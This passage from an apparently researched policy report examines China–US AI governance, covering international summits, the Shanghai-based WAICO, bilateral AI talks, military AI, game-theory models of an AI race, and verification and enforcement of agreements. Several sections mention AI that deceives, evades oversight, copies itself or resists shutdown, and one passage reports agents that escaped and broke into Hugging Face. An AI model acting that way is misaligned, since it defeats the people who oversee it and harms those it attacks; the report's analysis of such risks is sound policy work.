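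Six months later, China attended the next summit, in Seoul, but did not sign a more specific statement by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union. The ministers described models that might deceive people, evade human oversight or copy themselves, and they wanted governments to help define when such risks become too severe.

China signed a general warning about AI catastrophe but stayed out of the first attempt to define thresholds for that danger. Its reasons are unclear. It probably did not dismiss the risks, because four months later TC260's first framework listed AI that copies itself and seeks power among possible future dangers. Beijing may have worried that thresholds set by Washington and its allies would one day be used against Chinese models.

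At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. This is weak evidence that China was more worried about AI than they were, because the statement dealt largely with inclusion and sustainability. The British government complained that it did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

### Beijing's own proposals

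Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test systems and grade them by risk. It also calls for countries to respect one another's sovereignty, and it opposes technological barriers and exclusive groups. It supports UN discussions on a new international body for AI.

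The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology through infrastructure, data, open-source software, clean energy and training. A point on safety calls for risk assessment, shared information about threats and an emergency response. The plan doesn't name any capability that developers should avoid.

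China has had more success with this agenda at the United Nations than with anything on extreme risk. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on capacity-building that July, both without a vote. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both are non-binding and leave out military AI, so the two governments agreed on the easiest part of the subject.

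### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is to be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

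The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African states and 12 Asian states, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (*بقيادة صينية*, 2026). That makes 28, so China is presumably the twenty-ninth. If the breakdown is complete, neither the United States nor any member of the European Union has joined.

The members' choice of signatories suggests that they want a diplomatic and economic agreement. Of the five signatories named in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), only Kazakhstan's was a minister responsible for AI. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia a deputy head of the presidential staff.

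Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no power to inspect laboratories, test models or impose binding rules on members. It also gives no budget, voting system or date for starting work. WAICO has a legal text, founders and an address, but no track record yet.

The new organization will probably deal mainly with access to technology. When Xi offered training to developing countries the next day, he described AI as a "symphony" of international cooperation rather than one country's solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Most of the founding countries have no frontier developers, so access is the more pressing need for them.

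The word "safe" in WAICO's aims could cover work on catastrophic risk. But China is the only known member with companies near the frontier, so any limit WAICO adopted on frontier models would affect Chinese companies almost entirely. Accepting such a limit would be credible evidence that Beijing is concerned about AI risk, because it would constrain China's own companies, but nothing in the published aims suggests that Beijing intends to accept one.

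### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. White House and State Department technology officials led the American team. The head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, which suggests that Beijing saw AI partly as an issue in its relations with Washington. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

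Trump and Xi agreed to launch new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They left the details for later meetings.

The two governments then gave the subject to their trade negotiators. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that China's official account described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

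Two days before that meeting, CNN reported a near miss from the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. As Wang Zhiyuan retells it, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot while studying a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN based its story on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it did not know about the matter.

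Wang Zhiyuan thinks the dates may explain why AI got its own channel. Neither government has made that connection, and the two presidents had already agreed to AI talks in May, so the news report can't have started the process. But if CNN's account is right, an ordinary chatbot error brought the two countries close to a clash, without any machine escaping human control.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its 26 September announcement, China instead called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, about "AI-related risks and benefits" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

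The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses that term for AI of every kind, so he was not asking Beijing to discuss superhuman machines in particular. The word "benefits" in the Chinese version may matter more than the disagreement over the name, since it gives Beijing a reason to raise chips and market access in talks that Washington presents as about risk. On 28 September China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

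### What November produced

Both sides gave some idea of what they wanted from the next round. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the negotiators had been short of time in September and planned to deal with specific questions in November. Its article, carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that the negotiators begin by defining a major risk and a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The article also called for more countries to take part.

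This is one of the more practical proposals from a Chinese state outlet. A duty to report that a model has escaped, with consequences for failing to do so, would embarrass whichever country had the accident. However, the account does not speak for the delegation, and suggesting rules before a negotiation does not commit anyone to them.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, while the two countries continued to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller text of the same report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he expected the exchange to cover tests that developers run before releasing a model.

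Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails, but this was not yet an agreement with terms.

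The dialogue seems to have been a separate event. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks.

It is unclear whether officials met on that day or postponed the meeting. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, although both had been quick to announce the September agreement. By then the exchange had not produced a public definition of a serious incident, a shared test or a working procedure for alerts.

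Relations over technology had meanwhile worsened. On 4 December, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

China's record on military AI is mixed. In February 2023 it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a short call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague. It has not endorsed the American political declaration of the same year, under which armed forces should review, test and supervise their AI systems. In September 2024 about 60 countries supported a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries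 present signed a declaration, but neither China nor the United States did.

China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition is very narrow. In a 2022 paper for UN arms talks, Chinese diplomats described an unacceptable weapon as one that kills, acts without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, strikes indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five features, so it would exempt any weapon with an off switch, which most commanders would want anyway.

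China's firmest promise concerns nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China to match it.

The nuclear statement shows that Beijing is willing to say that a machine should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Beijing gave up little by saying so, because no leader is known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement does not cover AI that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response, where a false alarm could mislead the person who decides. It also provides no way to verify compliance.

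After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent claimed a broader agreement. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is his usual wording. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to more in private,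 but for now the only evidence is the word of an American official who wanted to present the trip as a success.

Even if both presidents meant to keep humans in charge of military AI, they would have to define human involvement. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If an officer approves a mission and an AI system then picks 500 targets, a government could claim that a human was involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

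In late November Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing. They supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian site El Balad (*الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي*). They also agreed to continue their dialogue on export controls. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, so Beijing had reasons besides AI governance to want a friendly statement.

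### Who would test the models and answer an alert

Bessent, who runs the US Treasury, and He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic and trade policy, lead the US–China dialogue. They have the political authority to make a deal, which the officials in Geneva lacked, but they don't test AI themselves and would need other agencies to carry out the deal.

On the American side, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, including Chinese ones. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the controls on chips. Chinese officials already suspect that foreign test reports are meant to discredit their companies, as Wang Lihong of the CAC complained in September, so a test by part of that department is unlikely to reassure them.

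Several Chinese bodies could serve as the contact for foreign governments on AI, but none is the clear choice. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models, the CAC has power over companies, and CnAISDA represents China abroad. An American official with a question about a Chinese model would therefore have to know which body had examined it and whether that body was allowed to answer.

Public statements do not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In late September, Wang Zhiyuan noted that the Chinese side had not said who would be responsible for the channel. He also saw an unresolved dispute over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security.

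The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the definition matters. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked a private company in the United States, so Washington might have treated it as a domestic crime. Beijing would have wanted to know whether the same agents could reach Chinese servers. If each government could judge for itself, China might have learned of the attack from the news rather than from Washington.

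A government also has to receive information before it can pass it on. Chinese companies already have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but that office has no hotline to Beijing. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation first because the federal government would probably move slowly.

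A warning can also be used against whoever gives it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new chip restrictions that the Commerce Department issued in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the dialogue on shared risks, also helps decide which chips China can use. If a Chinese official told him that a model had escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, Bessent could use the report to argue for further restrictions.

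Earlier channels failed for political reasons more often than technical ones. Beijing cut off several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although a telephone line existed. The Geneva talks ended with a change of president in Washington.

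The 2026 dialogue could end either way. It depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The dialogue has already survived some strain. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of *distillation*, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China objected but still sent its negotiators to New York.

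### An equal role and the suspicion of stalling

Beijing wants to help write the rules for AI as an equal, and it wants the United Nations to lead. The talks with Washington meet the first aim but not the second. Bessent said in his November speech that he wanted relations based on "balance and reciprocity", and two governments meet as equals in a bilateral dialogue, which they do not at an American-led summit. Beijing would value that status whether or not it feared AI, so its willingness to attend is weak evidence of fear.

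The other half looks unattainable for now, because Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. In its speeches, China asks for the UN to take the main role, but it is also building a separate organization, WAICO, in Shanghai. WAICO's founders promise to follow the UN Charter, but a body based in China without the United States as a member would give Beijing much more influence than it has at the UN.

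American officials suspect that China wants technology or time. 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識*, a report based on Reuters, says that Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on the day he described the agreement on military AI, and argued that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The accusations that Chinese developers used distillation to take American work without permission add to this suspicion.

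The events of 2026 give little support to the charge that China is playing for time. Talks would buy time only if Washington held something back while they continued, but it tightened its restrictions instead. Greer said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda. In November the United States stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Gulf News reports that the latest restrictions have slowed work on some Chinese models. A year of summits had not brought China relief, though it might still hope for some later.

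The worry about technology has more substance. A government that shares its full method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon also reveals which steps it considers hardest, and a list of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker. Officials could reduce this danger by comparing how they run and score tests while keeping the most sensitive questions to themselves, though they would learn less from each other.

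Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks also give the United States valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The argument is sound, but Chinese officials can read it too, which gives them a reason to reveal as little as possible.

Abiri argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has said he expects to compare practices for that stage. China already requires companies to test chatbots before release, though mostly for dangers other than helping with weapons or resisting shutdown. To adopt a shared minimum test for those two dangers, China would need to add questions to its existing procedure, while the United States would need to impose a requirement that Trump has resisted.

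## Whether fear of harm leads to cooperation

A government that fears an AI catastrophe may still refuse to limit its own developers. It would lose money and influence by doing so, and the danger would remain if its rival did not adopt similar limits. Whether Beijing's fear would lead it to accept limits therefore depends partly on what it expects Washington to do.

### A game between two countries

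A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when fear is enough to produce cooperation. Two countries each choose whether to show restraint or race. If no catastrophe happens, each gets 3 units when both show restraint and 2 when both race. A country that races alone gets 5, and its rival gets 0. A catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by L, whoever causes it. The probability of a catastrophe is p if one country races, q if both do and zero if neither does.

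| A country's expected result | Its rival restrains itself | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself | 3 | 0 − pL |
| It races | 5 − pL | 2 − qL |

If the rival restrains itself, restraint yields 3 units and racing yields 5 − pL. Restraint is therefore the best response when pL, the expected loss from racing alone, is at least 2.

If the rival races, restraint is the best response when −pL is at least 2 − qL, which simplifies to (q − p)L being at least 2. The country already faces the danger its rival creates, so the relevant danger is the amount its own racing would add.

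Suppose that both countries put the cost of a catastrophe at 20, four times what a lone racer can gain.

| p | q | pL | (q − p)L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | Both race |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 | Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | Both restrain themselves |

With probabilities of 5% and 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and end up with 0, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they call an AI race unavoidable.

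At 15% and 20%, a country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back (3 against 2), and prefers to race if it expects the other to race (−2 against −3). On these numbers, each country will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

If the risk is 15% when one country races and 30% when both do, restraint is better for each country whether or not the other races, so neither needs to trust the other. In the case where cooperation depends on trust, the risk from one country racing is also 15%, but a second racer adds only 5 percentage points instead of 15.

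### When one side is less worried

The countries might instead disagree about the probabilities, with Country A believing they are 5% and 10% and Country B believing they are 15% and 20%. Both still put the loss from a catastrophe at 20, and each knows what the other believes.

A races because, by its estimates, racing is better whatever B does. B would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows A will race, so its best response is to race too. The result is worth 0 to A and −2 to B, whereas mutual restraint would have been worth 3 to each. Cooperation fails even though both governments dread a catastrophe and B thinks the race has a one-in-five chance of causing one.

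More fear on one side does not solve the problem. If B believed the probabilities were 15% and 30%, it would hold back alone while A raced ahead. A government known to be very frightened therefore gives its rival an opportunity, so it has some reason to look calmer than it is. This makes Beijing's attitude, or Washington's, even harder to judge from public statements.

An agreement with inspections could help even when beliefs differ. A gets 3 if it keeps a promise of restraint. If it cheats, it gets 4 if B doesn't notice, but 0 if B finds out in time to race as well. A will therefore comply if it thinks the chance of being caught in time is above 25%. Inspections can make up for some of A's lack of fear, as long as B's threat to resume racing is believable.

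The two governments' real estimates of the danger are unknown, but Trump's talk of a scam in September and CAICT's ranking of the risks suggest that they differ. The country that is behind in AI may also feel less risk than the leader. The American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) raised loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing that April, and reported in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue. They were advocates describing their own trip, and a willingness to talk doesn't show that the two sides would estimate the danger similarly.

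### What published models of the race add

The most similar published game is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one half.

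A country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating against a cautious rival. If that gain is larger than the shared loss c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so mutual caution is stable if c is above 1.6.

In the RAND model, the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country always does best to accelerate if the other does. However great the danger, a country can safely hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Abraham and colleagues recognise that this result would change if a second country accelerating added to the risk, but they leave that possibility, along with differing perceptions, to later work.

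In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same feature. He considers a race already under way, in which both players will suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. When a player compares waiting with deploying, the harm from the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system they expect to lose from. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race.

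In the two-country game, Tan's cancellation happens when q equals p. It is a serious objection to the view that enough fear will stop a race, but it depends on strong assumptions, including that the winner takes nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest.

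A second racer also probably adds danger. Competition can push both developers to cut testing, and a follower that publishes its model's weights gives dangerous abilities to people whom the leader would have refused. An accident might therefore change a government's choice if it showed that the government's own programme was making matters worse, but evidence that the rival's programme was dangerous would not.

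*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It compares the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence with the benefit of winning safely, and assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its model, if two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause becomes stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the ratio were above about 8.9. Between those values, whether a state pauses depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too.

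In this model, the state that is behind must expect more harm than the leader does before it will pause, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. China is generally behind, so if both governments feared catastrophe equally, Beijing would be harder to persuade. The model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the follower races, which is what American opponents of a pause expect.

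Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. But nearly all their evidence is Western: American polls, open letters, an order by President Biden and the British summit. The only evidence that might apply to China is the Bletchley Declaration, which Beijing had other reasons to sign. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

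*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose over time how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. The model describes profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

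They also find that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Joint safety research could therefore make restraint more likely even if neither government has yet promised it.

Fear of defeat has a narrower effect than the debate in Washington suggests, because it gives a country a reason to race only if its rival is racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a threshold for a stable mutual pause: if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough. That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. Likewise, in the two-country game, the payoff of 0 for holding back alone matters only if the rival races. An American who fears a Chinese victory therefore has good reason to demand proof that China is holding back, but that fear alone is no reason to break an agreement that China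 is keeping.

Several other papers reach similar conclusions by argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the contest a trust dilemma. It argues that the beliefs that would make the United States race, such as that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) found that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

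Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn the United States against provoking it. Leonard Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Knowing whether the other side complies

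Governments can count missiles from satellites, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same laboratories and disagree about who is ahead or whether anyone has cheated.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's new abilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A rule that covers only released models, such as China's filing system for chatbots, would not address this problem.

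How quickly cheating is detected can decide whether it is worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of using AI chips to enforce agreements, puts a cheater's chance of winning the resulting race near 50% if the other side notices quickly, and much higher if it does not. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, losing or catastrophe is worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating with a 50% chance of victory is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised the cheater's chance to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.28, more than keeping the agreement.

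Most verification proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can find these buildings more easily than they can work out what the chips inside are computing. Chip counts also become less informative as developers build more capable models with less computing power, which Chinese companies have worked hard to do because they are short of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment, so that an agreement need not rely on a single method.

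Arms control shows why such checks matter. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on missile launchers in 1972 partly because each could monitor the other's launchers by satellite. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention that year, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme. Training a forbidden AI model would be harder to detect from space than a missile silo, as work in a biological weapons laboratory is.

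China has accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many of them at industrial sites. This undermines the claim that Beijing would never let outsiders check its companies, although a leading AI laboratory has far more valuable secrets than most chemical plants.

Rivals can also build trust by working together on safety, but sharing information on some topics is risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperating on tests for CBRN weapons could leak sensitive security information to the other side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) nevertheless suggests that these weapons may be the most workable early topic for technical exchange, because neither government wants knowledge about them to reach third parties.

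These two views are compatible if officials compare methods but keep the test questions secret. Research on verification may be safer still, because a better way to prove what a chip has been doing gives little direct help to a weapons programme.

Cooperation on cyberattacks is harder. Asia Society expects them to be among the first topics discussed because both sides recognise the danger, but it also calls the subject particularly sensitive, given American complaints about Chinese operations against critical infrastructure. Each government wants to keep its own ability to attack, so it would discuss its fear of criminals with powerful hacking models much more readily than it would reveal the methods its own agencies use.

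### A limit that a follower could accept

In the two-country game, mutual restraint gives each side 3 units. A real freeze might preserve the leader's advantage, giving it 4 units and the follower 1. The follower would then hold back only if the expected loss, pL, were at least 4. With a 15% risk and a loss of 20, pL is only 3, so the follower races and the leader then races too. The agreement fails because its terms are unequal, although trust could have sustained it between equals.

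This is close to Beijing's complaint that Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead. Beijing could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still reject those terms.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes the crisis as evidence that a large enough threat can lead rivals to cooperate quickly. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

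China had not yet tested a bomb when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. It denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and exploded its first device in October 1964. In July 1996 it carried out its last announced test and declared a moratorium, and that September it signed the much stricter Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

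The danger of nuclear war was no smaller in 1963 than in 1996, but by 1996 China had a working arsenal and had finished the tests it wanted. This is only one case, and China's foreign relations had also changed greatly by then. Still, it suggests that Beijing is more likely to accept a limit on AI when it thinks its own technology is good enough, by which point Chinese models would also be more dangerous.

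Negotiators could try to avoid that delay by letting the follower catch up or by paying it to wait. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing strategy in which the leading firm pauses while a firm that is behind keeps going. Beijing would like that arrangement, but American politicians would probably call it surrender.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war to stop an American intelligence explosion. The two governments then agree to monitoring, mostly of the United States. As part of the deal, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

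Sharing the gains would make a large difference in the two-country game. If a lone racer had to give 1.5 of its 5 units to the country that held back, both countries would hold back even at the low probabilities of 5% and 10%, where they would otherwise race. Tan also recommends sharing the prize. But a country that had just won the race might be too powerful for anyone to force it to share, so sharing would have to begin before the race ended.

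*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty that would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council and let each check compliance independently. That would satisfy Beijing's wish to help write the rules as an equal. But the treaty would also stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, so whichever country was ahead when it took effect might stay ahead.

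### Whether Beijing could enforce a limit at home

Even if Xi signed such a treaty and meant to keep it, Chinese companies and local officials might break it. A mayor who depends on an AI company for jobs and tax revenue has a reason to warn it before an inspection. A regulator under Party control may hesitate to stop a laboratory that senior leaders have praised. A company might split a forbidden training run into pieces that each fall below the legal limit, or use unregistered chips.

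China's environmental record shows that this is a real danger. When Beijing ordered cities to clean up their air in the 2010s, some local officials falsified the readings. In Xi'an, they stuffed gauze into the monitoring equipment. Matters improved after the central government sent its own inspectors, who did not answer to the local authorities.

The closest precedent for an AI treaty is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. China had agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions were rising again. A year later they used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and emissions soon fell.

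Beijing gained little from the illegal production and probably did not want it, but its inspectors failed to stop it for years. The central government corrected the failure after foreign measurements exposed it. Both sides of the argument can use this case. Nobody has a comparable way to detect from abroad a secret training run, and a delay of several years might be fatal with AI.

Frontier AI is easier to police than foam in that only a few Chinese companies can train a leading model, and they need large data centres to do it, whereas small workshops could make or use CFC-11. The state can control such companies when it wants to, as it showed in 2023 when they held back their chatbots. It would have more trouble with the many smaller groups that can modify an open-weight model after its release. A treaty would therefore be easier to enforce if it limited the training and release of the most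 capable models than if it tried to control every later use.

The central power that makes enforcement possible would also help the government cheat. If the leadership decided to break the treaty in secret, no independent regulator or court could expose it. Foreign monitors would have to watch for both companies that deceive Beijing and companies that act on its orders.

A leadership that feared catastrophe might welcome such monitoring, because it would reveal what local officials were hiding. A leadership that planned to cheat would want to keep foreigners out, but so would an honest one that feared spies. If Beijing agreed to inspections of its own laboratories, that would therefore be strong evidence that it was concerned about AI, while a refusal would be much harder to interpret.

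Enforcement is weak in the United States as well as in China. In June 2026, Asia Society found that neither the Chinese nor the American government had an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The American centre with the most expertise relied on voluntary arrangements with companies and had no power over releases. An executive order that month asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they could decline.

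Asia Society attributes the collapse of the Geneva talks mainly to this gap, although the change of US president could have ended them anyway. The gap also complicates the dialogue agreed in 2026. If both presidents promised to stop dangerous training runs, Xi would have to decide which agency should look for them, and Trump would first need a law or an order authorizing someone to stop them.
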